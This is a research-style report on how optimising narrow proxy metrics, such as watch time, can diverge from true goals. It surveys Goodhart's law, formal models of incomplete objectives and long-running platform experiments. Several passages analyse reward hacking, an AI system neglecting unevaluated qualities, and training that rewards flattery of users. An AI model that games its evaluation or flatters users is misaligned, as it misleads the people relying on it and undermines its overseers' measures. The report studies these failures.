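# Narrow short-term metrics versus broader data and long-term goals in machine learning

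## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning builds software that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, and this adjustment needs a numerical target. Designers rarely have a number that measures what they want, so they use one they can collect cheaply and soon, such as clicks, costs or approval ratings. This report examines how much damage that substitution does and how to repair it.

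A video service that wants satisfied viewers can't measure satisfaction directly from its server logs. The logs do record how many minutes each person watched, so the company might train its recommendation system to pick videos that increase watch time. YouTube reasoned this way in 2012, though it has since changed its objective. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a post on YouTube's blog explaining that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

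The *true goal* is what the designers, or the people whom the system affects, want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case it is viewer satisfaction. Watch time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. It is also the *objective*, because the company trains its system to increase it. If the company only tracked average watch time on a dashboard and trained on something else, watch time would still be a proxy but not the objective. *Signal* is a broader term for any recorded data that helps someone estimate how good an outcome was. Signals that record a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or minutes spent watching, are called *engagement*. Survey answers, quality ratings and user settings are *non-engagement signals*. The *horizon* is the length of time until the outcomes that the designers optimise for or judge the system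 on. Minutes watched tonight have a horizon of hours, while *retention*, whether people keep coming back over weeks or months, has a longer one.

It also matters whether a piece of data is an input or the outcome. A model's *inputs* are the data it predicts from, and its *outcome* is what it learns to predict. The video service might use a viewer's history and the length of each video as inputs, with minutes watched as the outcome. The company could keep adding inputs for years, and the model would still be predicting minutes watched.

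In a 2017 study that Thomas and Uminsky describe, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a future stroke. Several of the strongest predictors made no sense as risk factors: an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy. The records showed strokes only as billing codes, which a patient gets only by having access to care, going to a doctor and receiving the right tests. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care, and richer records would presumably have made it better at doing so. This kind of systematic error, where the outcome a model learns to predict differs from the outcome that matters, is called *label bias*.

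The argument makes two claims. The first is that optimising an easy, short-term measure causes unintended harm. The second is that broadening the system's data and goals reduces that harm. People tend to accept or reject both claims together, but the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, training on watch time could fill a feed with junk, and using a survey might not remove it.

The first half also has a mild and a severe version, and evidence for the mild one is not evidence for the severe one. The mild version is that the proxy leaves viewers a little less satisfied than they could have been. The severe version is that the company pushes the proxy so far that satisfaction stops rising or starts to fall, which is called *over-optimisation*.

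### Four meanings of broadening

Broadening can mean any of four changes. The video service could add inputs, such as a transcript of every video and the hour of the day, while still predicting minutes watched. It could add objectives by training on both minutes watched and survey answers about whether the time felt well spent. It could lengthen the horizon by judging a new recommendation system on how many viewers still come back three months later. Or it could bring in more people's judgements by asking parents, video makers or the targets of a rumour what a good recommendation would be.

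In practice, a system can easily have one of these without the others. Engineers can use survey answers as a model's input or as its objective. If the model uses last month's answers to predict how many minutes people will watch tonight, the company knows more about its viewers but is still optimizing for minutes watched. A longer horizon can also leave the proxy unchanged, since the company may simply count minutes over a year, and a compulsive viewer scores very well on that measure. Surveying more people changes nothing unless their answers affect the objective, or at least the decision whether to launch.

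Adding objectives complicates the design, because designers of AI systems typically have to write an objective function. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) describes this as turning complex inputs into a single number that stands in for an abstract goal. A designer with two objectives therefore has to decide how many minutes of watching are worth one point on the survey, or else set a minimum for one quantity and raise the other. Either choice involves a judgement about the true goal, which the designer can get wrong.

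### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The first half of the argument is older than its application to AI. It is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who joined the Bank of England in 1968 and recalls the episode behind it in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). The Bank had asked him whether it could predict how much money people in Britain would want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. In 1970 he reported a fairly stable relationship, which the Bank used as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, lending and "broad money", a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relationship implied.

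The pattern of failures intrigued Goodhart. The relationship for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed stable. In most developed countries, the worst failure almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote": once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. Even this founding example has a rival explanation. Critics at the time blamed loose monetary policy, whereas Goodhart attributed much of the failure to banks' new freedom to compete for deposits.

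Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had been offering versions of the same idea since 1969. The idea, now called Campbell's law, is that the more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it monitors. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where superiors judged departments by this rate, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. In another example, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers.

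Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He and many others assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that a 1956 essay had already doubted this. The argument against narrow metrics, the proposal to use several, and the main doubt about that proposal were therefore all in place half a century ago.

The sentence that most people quote came later, from a paper on the auditing of British universities. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is better written than Goodhart's but less careful, because it omits his qualifier "tend". Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure, a wording reproduced in *The Issue of Proxies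 and Choice Architectures* (2022). Of the three formulations, only Campbell's addresses policies that leave people worse off, which is a separate problem from a measure no longer being informative.

*The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* attributes the measure's failure to people changing their behaviour in response to it, both those who set the target and those who have to meet it. That explanation fits an academic who pads a list of publications. It fits the video service less well, because a model can find videos that hold attention without pleasing anyone, even if no video maker has changed anything. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four mechanisms, of which gaming is only one.

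### The argument applied to AI

The data scientist Rachel Thomas first made the case in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019). She then developed it with the mathematician David Uminsky, most fully in their journal article, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022). Their central point is that training a model consists of optimising a measure. In most uses of statistics a measure may or may not become a target, but in machine learning it is the target from the start, and the software is very good at optimising it.

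They describe four problems, at greatest length in the 2020 preprint. The first is that a proxy differs from what people care about. Clicks are used to measure what users like, arrests to measure crime, and test scores to measure good teaching.

The second is gaming. When the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were. Software that grades essays in at least 22 American states gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contained enough sophisticated words.

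Third, metrics favour the short term, because click rates and quarterly earnings are much easier to count than trust. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its staff to sell more products to each existing customer. Staff responded by opening 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The case is awkward for the argument, though, because the bank had chosen the number of products per customer as a measure of long-term customer relationships, and this concern for the long term did not prevent the fraud.

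Their last complaint is that companies count clicks and minutes in settings designed to increase both, so the counts are poor evidence of what people would choose elsewhere. A study they cite found 1,818 "dark patterns" (designs that obstruct or mislead the user) on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping sites.

To address these problems, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of metrics, commissioning external audits of algorithms, combining metrics with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, especially the people the system will affect most. The recommendation for audits was added in 2022 and does not appear in the preprint.

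The slate of metrics mostly adds objectives. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring, on the theory that staff will find several measures harder to game than one. They also mention SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that set performance metrics over three time horizons. Qualitative accounts matter because nobody can foresee everything that users will experience, or therefore choose all the right metrics in advance. The case for involving those affected is similar and rather persuasive. Thomas remarks that most teachers could have foreseen what would follow from judging teachers mainly by test scores. An audit is a way to find out that a proxy has failed, and isn't broadening in any of the four senses. None of the remedies consists of giving a model more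 inputs, which matters when someone cites this work in favour of collecting more data.

The most direct objection is to the slate of metrics. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that including every possible metric, of fairness for instance, still leaves the problem of selecting the right ones, which takes conceptual work. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that the qualities people want in a metric often conflict, and that some problems cannot be solved with metrics at all. Thomas and Uminsky advise against reducing the slate to a single score. A committee reviewing a system can follow that advice, but in practice an engineer who has to write one objective function mostly cannot.

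Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, and they support it with case studies. They chose cases in which metrics had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often metrics go wrong or what would have happened under a different measure. Several, including the hospitals and the bank, involve no machine learning. Some of the others depend on inference. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019 and found that YouTube had recommended one of them, by the Russian state outlet RT, from an extraordinary number of channels. Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. He may be right, but the video had only about 55,000 views. The remedies have even less support, because Thomas and Uminsky name Clifford Chance and SoftBank as firms that adopted broader measures but do not report what happened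 afterwards.

### What other kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model can prove that a proxy must fail under stated assumptions, but not that any real service meets those assumptions. The most direct test of the first half of the argument is a long experiment in which a company withholds a change from a random group of users, called a *holdout*, for months and compares them with everyone else. This experiment measures only what the company records. A *surrogate index* avoids the wait by predicting a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, but it can fail without warning when a new product breaks the relationship between them. Field experiments on social media ranking show cause and effect in real users, but usually over weeks rather than years.

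Audits can show that a system in use predicts the wrong outcome, but they provide much less evidence about whether a corrected version helps anyone. In training experiments on language models, researchers can optimize a proxy as far as they like if they accept some other measurable quantity as the true goal. Companies' reports on changes to their own objectives are more realistic than laboratory work, but companies choose what to disclose and often change several things at once. A simulation can cover a period too long to observe, though the simulated people behave as the programmer assumed. Studies that consult more people show what those people would choose, but seldom whether the resulting system treats them any better.

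## Mathematical models of incomplete and noisy objectives

A proxy can go wrong because it is noisy or because it leaves out part of what matters, and extra signals repair these two faults to very different degrees. Mathematical models can quantify the difference. The calculations with round numbers below are this report's own unless the sentence credits a paper.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

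In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. They describe four mechanisms that can break the relationship between the metric and the goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus a random error, the options at the top of the ranking are partly good and partly lucky, so a video with record watch time is probably worse than its record suggests. Extremal failure happens when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which anyone checked it. An extra half hour of viewing may be a good sign in someone who watches for an hour a day but a bad one in someone who watches for nine hours. In causal failure, the regulator's action breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in test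 technique and their scores rise for reasons unrelated to the subject. Adversarial failure requires other people with their own goals. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant recount with some suspicion, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The paper doesn't classify the mechanisms by whether extra signals help, and only a footnote mentions that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics". Its definitions suggest that extra signals are most likely to help with noise, because independent errors partly cancel. A new signal helps against extremal failure only if it still works where the old one breaks down. A survey of the nine-hour viewers might still work there, but five engagement counts that engineers checked only on ordinary users will probably all fail together.

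Causal failure comes mostly from not knowing what causes what, which an experiment can reveal but additional correlated measures can't. A second measure that the intervention doesn't affect can at least show that the metric has stopped tracking the goal. Adversaries usually find it harder to cheat on seven criteria than on one, which was the theory behind Clifford Chance's bonus scheme, but this protection lasts only until someone finds a trick that raises all seven scores.

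### Averaging noisy signals

Suppose a video service ranks videos by the mean of k proxies for their true value, which has a variance of 1 across videos. Each proxy contains an error shared by all the proxies, with variance 0.5, and an error of its own, with variance 1. Autoplay might cause a shared error because it inflates clicks, minutes watched and return visits. The true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

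Averaging k proxies divides the variance of their separate errors by k but does not reduce the shared error. The score's variance is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 1/k, where the 1 comes from true value. The expected true value per unit of score is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1/k), which is 0.40 for one proxy, 0.50 for two and 0.59 for five. It stays below 0.67 however many proxies are averaged.

Adding a different kind of signal helps more than adding more signals of the same kind. Suppose we add to the five proxies one survey question whose own error is as large as theirs, but which autoplay doesn't affect. With the best weighting, the figure rises from 0.59 to 0.71, which is higher than any number of the original proxies could achieve. By this calculation, a company that already logs forty kinds of click would gain much more from a mediocre survey than from logging another kind of click.

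Noise of this sort does only mild damage. A video with a higher score still has a higher expected value, so selecting more strictly for high scores doesn't hurt the service, though it gains less than the scores suggest. But this depends on the normal distribution. Suppose a single proxy has an error with a standard deviation of 1 for 99 videos in 100, and of 10 for the remaining one, perhaps because bots have raised or lowered its score. The expected true value is then 1.87 for a video that scores 4, 0.34 for one that scores 6 and 0.10 for one that scores 10, because a score that high nearly always comes from a large error. So noise alone can produce over-optimisation if a few of the errors are large enough. Extra signals are quite effective in this case, since a second measure with independent errors will rarely have a large error on the same video.

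### Leaving something out

Incomplete objectives are harder to repair. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person wants more of each of L attributes. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes this proxy. Each attribute has a minimum value.

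If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could still improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. The theorem concerns the set of feasible combinations of attributes that give at least a chosen level of utility. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, however low, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to the chosen level or below. Loosely, "bounded" means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Given some technical conditions,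 diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this. The result does not depend on the choice of optimisation algorithm. Conversely, where the set is unbounded, a machine can push some proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The paper's example is a content service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot, utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

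This report calculated the following example, using a minimum of zero for every attribute for simplicity. The attributes start at (2, 2, 6.8, 6.8), where the last two values are rounded up from 6.78. Diversity and well-being are high, and utility is 17.6. The machine raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally. Utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then only 10 out of a possible 14.1, so the machine continues until it reaches (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1.

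Most of the damage comes very late. Utility doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy reaches 13.6, or 96% of its maximum, and it falls by 3.4 points over the last 4% of the proxy's range. An engineer who watched only the proxy would see smooth improvement throughout.

Adding diversity as a third objective with equal weight moves the machine's endpoint to (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0), where utility is 17.3. This is well above the 14.1 reached with two objectives but still slightly worse than doing nothing. Only a proxy that includes all four attributes keeps utility at 20. With k equally weighted attributes, final utility is 10 times the square root of k, so each added objective raises utility by less than the one before.

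Two features of the example call for some caution. First, whether the machine leaves people worse off depends on how well off they were at the start. A service that began at 15 would gain from the proxy with three attributes. Second, the floor of zero caps the loss, whereas the theorem's unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall very far. Community well-being might be such an attribute, but content diversity can hardly get worse than a feed with one kind of video.

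The same model can treat a delayed effect as another omitted attribute. Suppose the fourth attribute is viewers' trust in the service next year. A proxy built from this month's numbers omits it, so the machine reduces it for the same reason as before. Lengthening the horizon then amounts to adding one objective. It protects next year's trust but not the other attributes the proxy omits.

### Updating the objective

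Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's most developed remedy is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person picks the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the extra utility from a small increase per unit of resources used. They prove that optimising those attributes raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its state when the person chose them.

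In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, it is 0.25 each for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 each for diversity and well-being, so the designers' incomplete proxy was initially the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, the guarantee no longer holds, and the person should turn the machine off. The proxy therefore yields 20 if someone stops the machine at that point, compared with 14.1 if it keeps running.

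The guarantee requires the machine to be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when it must do so to increase the proxy. Without that assumption, the machine could destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, and the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and it must not obstruct the person who makes them.

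The hardest condition to meet is that the person must see the current state of every attribute and know how much each matters at that moment. This is easier than writing down a complete objective in advance, but the designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, and now they must notice when it has become scarce. Delayed effects make this harder, since a loss of viewers' trust today may show up only after dozens of updates.

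An alternative is to forbid the machine from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In the example, this prevents all the harm but also all the benefit, because the service starts with its resources fully in use and can't raise both revenue and engagement quality unless something else falls. Combining the two remedies does reach the optimum, but it requires the assumptions of both. The person lets the machine trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive, holds the rest constant and then chooses again.

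### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists had studied a version of this problem thirty years earlier, with employees in place of machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. In one of their examples, a builder remodels a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail.

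The builder chooses how to divide his attention among these tasks. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on detail, so he moves all his attention to speed. If a job done without care is worthless to the owner, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Dislike of such risk had been the usual explanation for weak incentives.

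Holmstrom and Milgrom's result assumes that workers enjoy working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed wage still does some work and is willing to divide his effort as the owner asks. This assumption doesn't apply to software, and a ranking system can't rank anything without an objective. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is probably to optimise the measurable quantity only gently, starting from behaviour that the designers already trust.

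Their model also shows when rewarding the measurable part is a good idea. Suppose a school can measure how well a teacher conveys basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If the school measures basic skills exactly and the teacher teaches some of both, the best reward per unit is B1 − B2 × (C12/C22). B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C12 is how much effort on one makes further effort on the other harder for the teacher, and C22 is how quickly effort on thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it.

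With both values set to 1, a ratio C12/C22 of 0.5 means the two kinds of teaching compete, and the best reward is 0.5. At a ratio of 1 they compete completely, and the best reward is zero. At a ratio of −0.5, teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, and the best reward rises to 1.5. Whether a narrow metric does harm therefore depends on whether the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete or support each other, and no theorem can determine that for a particular service.

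Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper treats the long term as an unmeasured task. A worker can use a machine to produce goods today or can look after it, and accountants are bad at tracking the machine's value. An employer who owns the machine should therefore keep the reward for output weak. Alternatively, the worker can own the machine, which makes strong rewards for output safe because the worker bears the cost of neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants' long-term value, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A recommendation algorithm can't own anything, so for now only the first solution, weak rewards, applies to it.

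### Why more use need not mean more value

The models so far assume that the proxy correctly measures its own part of the goal, but engagement may not do even that. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set aside the usual explanation, a greedy company, and consider a platform that only wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behavior.

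Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two sides. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that it wants to continue. The impulsive side takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. They call p the content's "moreishness", from "moreish", a word for food that is hard to stop eating.

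In the first phase of a visit, the reflective side enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. It would then like to leave, but the impulsive side keeps going for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each taking up time worth W. The expected length of a visit is therefore 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and its expected utility is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p). Greater moreishness, meaning a higher p, makes the visit longer and lowers its expected utility.

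When v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user views five items and gets a utility of 10 if the content has no moreishness. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the user views nine items and gets 6. If it instead improves the content so that q rises to 0.89, the user also views nine items but gets 18. Both changes lead to the same session length, so an A/B test of that metric, which compares randomly chosen groups of users, would show the same success for both.

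Raising p further makes visits longer, up to 15 items, where the user's utility is exactly zero. Beyond that point the user suddenly stops coming, although the platform's numbers had improved steadily until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero utility.

They also prove that maximising engagement gives nearly the best possible utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.1, item values stay within 0.05 of 3 and the best content holds users for five items, their bound limits the loss to 0.84, out of a utility of about 10. When higher engagement doesn't mean higher utility, the two possible reasons are moreishness and content that takes longer to deliver less, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would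 have been enough.

The platform needs a signal that changes differently in the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys, though they note that these yield orders of magnitude less data than engagement logs. They would use the answers mainly to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, and would rely on engagement only where the two agree. The platform can also ask users how long they wanted to stay. The difference between that and how long they did stay gives an estimate of p. Adding more detailed inputs to a model that still predicts session length would not resolve the ambiguity.

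The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a technical one. It also assumes that users predict their own experience correctly. This second assumption limits the harm, because users leave before their expected utility drops below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem yields unlimited losses only when utility has no such floor. A user who keeps wrongly expecting the next session to be better could end up with utility below zero.

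### What a far-sighted platform gives up

Few companies will serve users well if they lose most of their engagement by doing so. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) calculates how much engagement a platform would lose, using a model in which it shows each user two items per visit. Popular items have modest value to everyone, while niche items have high value to a small fraction of users and negative value to the rest. The user picks one of the two items or does something else.

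For any fixed degree of patience on the platform's part, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item when niche fans are rare enough. A click counts the same whether the user loves the item or merely tolerates it, and in the main example a user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time. Lengthening the horizon therefore does not change this result while the objective remains engagement.

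The alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item. If the user's choices suggest no special taste for the niche, the platform goes back to showing only popular items. As fans of the niche become very rare, the formulas imply that about 91% of other users ignore the niche item the first time they see it and are shown only popular items from then on. The table shows the effect of switching to this policy for different weights the platform might put on each visit relative to the previous one.

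| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A far-sighted platform loses almost no engagement by serving users' utility, because a brief period of exploration is a tiny part of a long relationship. The policy doesn't measure utility, though in this version the designers must know how tastes are distributed. Besbes and colleagues drop that requirement in simulations with a simpler rule and a different distribution of tastes. They find a similar pattern when enough of the niche items' value is concentrated in a few users.

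The 50% improvement in average utility is less impressive than it looks, because practically all of it goes to niche fans, while other users lose slightly during the exploration. If niche fans are 1% of users, the model values a niche item at 99 for each of them and at −1 for everyone else, compared with 1 for a popular item. The model also has no moreish content. It shows that engagement and utility can be reconciled with little loss when the problem is undiscovered taste, which differs from the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

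### How much a safe proxy has to convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain before an agent far more capable than a recommendation system can safely maximise it. The paper considers objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. It defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, set between the performance of an agent acting at random and the much worse performance of one skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective.

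Their theorem shows that the required number of bits is at least D/a. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For any given outcome, a capable agent has some average chance of being able to bring it about if it tried, taken across the environments it might be in. The quantity a is the highest such average for any outcome. Intuitively, the designer needs to give the agent a list of roughly 1/a safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable.

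Marklund and colleagues conclude that the number is prohibitive. For a coding agent in a company, they suggest that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome, which is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. These are informal estimates, not part of the theorem. The bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the plain text of a short novel, if the threshold is 0.5, the value for an arbitrary objective is 0.01 and the chance of reaching a given outcome is one in a million.

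The theorem also assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of one another, so knowing that a blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout one minute longer. In an extension, the paper groups outcomes that share the same value and argues that the bound stays just as large if the members of a group are all attainable or all unattainable. This step is the weakest, because a group such as "the power grid runs much as it did last year" is surely within reach of a very capable agent in almost any environment. One such group would bring a close to 1 and remove most of the multiplication, which is the argument's main amplifier, though D could still be large.

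Limiting the agent's capability can substitute for the missing information. Marklund and colleagues prove that with any amount of information, however small, some proxy, optimised to some degree, does better than the best uninformed behaviour. The result requires that some of the equally promising uninformed policies would turn out better than others. They model the limit on capability as a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early.

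The four-attribute service shows why this works. Increasing its two-attribute proxy helps users until the proxy reaches 10, and leaves them better off than at the start until it reaches 13.6, so a weak optimiser that stalls at 11 is more useful than a perfect one. But the theorem shows only that a good stopping point exists. Finding it requires some independent information about the true goal, and researchers have tried to locate it in experiments on reward models. Stopping early also gives up whatever a more capable system could have achieved. Marklund and colleagues suspect that continually updating the objective would do better, but leave open when this averts catastrophe.

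### Spare resources and chosen weights

Much of the pessimism in these models comes from fixed resources, which make every gain in one attribute require a loss in another. But a service may not be using all its resources. If the four-attribute example starts at (2, 2, 5, 5), the squares add up to only 58, and the machine can raise revenue and engagement quality to 5 each without reducing the other two attributes. This increases utility from 14 to 20, and the conflict begins only after that. A badly built service may have years of such improvements ahead of it, during which a crude proxy works well and people come to trust it before it becomes unreliable.

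Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make finite resources an axiom and apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI training. Their agent responds partly to its evaluation score and partly to the true goal. They prove that it always puts less effort than is ideal into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover. This is a weaker claim than saying that those qualities get worse. In their model, a larger budget improves every quality, covered or not, because the agent always gives the uncovered ones some weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because their machine gives omitted attributes no weight and can take resources away from them.

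Wang and Huang also doubt that evaluation can keep up with AI agents that use many tools. They count at least one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, that makes 55 qualities for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The count treats every interaction as equally worth checking, which is unlikely, but it does show how hard it could be to list everything that matters.

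Even a complete list of qualities needs weights. Wang and Huang argue that a quality can lose effort even when evaluators observe it, because the reward for it is too small. Their example is flattery. If human raters can't easily tell a pleasant wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, training gives too much weight to pleasing the user. They claim that a quality gains effort when its reward is above its true importance and loses effort when its reward is below it. This can't be right in general, because the effort a quality receives depends on its weight relative to the others. If an evaluation covers only one of two equally important qualities and undervalues it slightly, that quality still gains effort, because the uncovered one is undervalued more.

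Errors in the weights can reduce utility as much as omitting an attribute. Suppose the designers of the content service measure all four attributes, including well-being, but give advertising revenue three times the weight of each of the others. The machine settles at (8.7, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9), where utility is 17.3, the same as if they had weighted three attributes correctly and omitted the fourth.

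## Long-running experiments: do short-term gains turn into long-term losses?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine steadily raises its proxy metric while depleting everything the proxy omits. If real services behave like this, some changes that improve a company's metrics after two weeks should worsen them after a year. A company can check by keeping the experiment running that long.

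A long-running experiment randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, keeps them in the same group for months, and measures the same metric early and late. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise comes from the change itself. Often only a small group, called a holdout, stays on the old version.

Long-running experiments are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

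A short test can mislead when a change has both a quick effect and a slow one. Suppose a news service makes its headlines more enticing. Visits rise by 1% at once, but some readers gradually lose trust, which eventually reduces visits by 1.5%. According to the workshop's participants, the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. At that pace, 28% of the loss has appeared after two weeks, and the test shows a net gain of 0.6%. The gain disappears after about seven weeks, and the service eventually has a net loss of 0.5%. If the eventual loss from reduced trust were 0.8% instead, the net gain would shrink to 0.2% but remain a gain. The dispute is therefore about how often the slow effect outweighs the quick one.

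### Changes whose effect reversed

Facebook ran one of the longest of these experiments. For a random group of users, it removed some of the "quality" terms from its ranking formula, including those that push down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, take the first result from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They do not say how large the later decline was.

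YouTube saw a short-term loss turn into a long-term gain when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. This account comes from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, as reported in a 2017 management book, so it is the company's own success story, and it gives no figure for the later gain.

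Facebook had a similar result when it began sending users only the notifications it judged relevant. The time they spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group, as Meta's analytics team reported in 2022.

Researchers deliberately made search results worse on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, found that users put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task, but "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". Sigerson and colleagues list this among the reversals, though it isn't quite one, because the two results concern different metrics. The change would have looked like a failure to a company that counted visits but probably like a success to one that counted queries, so the choice of metric mattered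 at least as much as the length of the test.

The Facebook ranking experiment shows how a company could launch a harmful change. The YouTube and notification cases show how it could reject a good one, which is harder to notice because a company that cancels a change in the third week never sees what the results would have been by the third month. In the ranking cases, the improvement came from adding a term for quality to the objective. The longer test only revealed the benefit of that term, which would have looked like a loss after three weeks.

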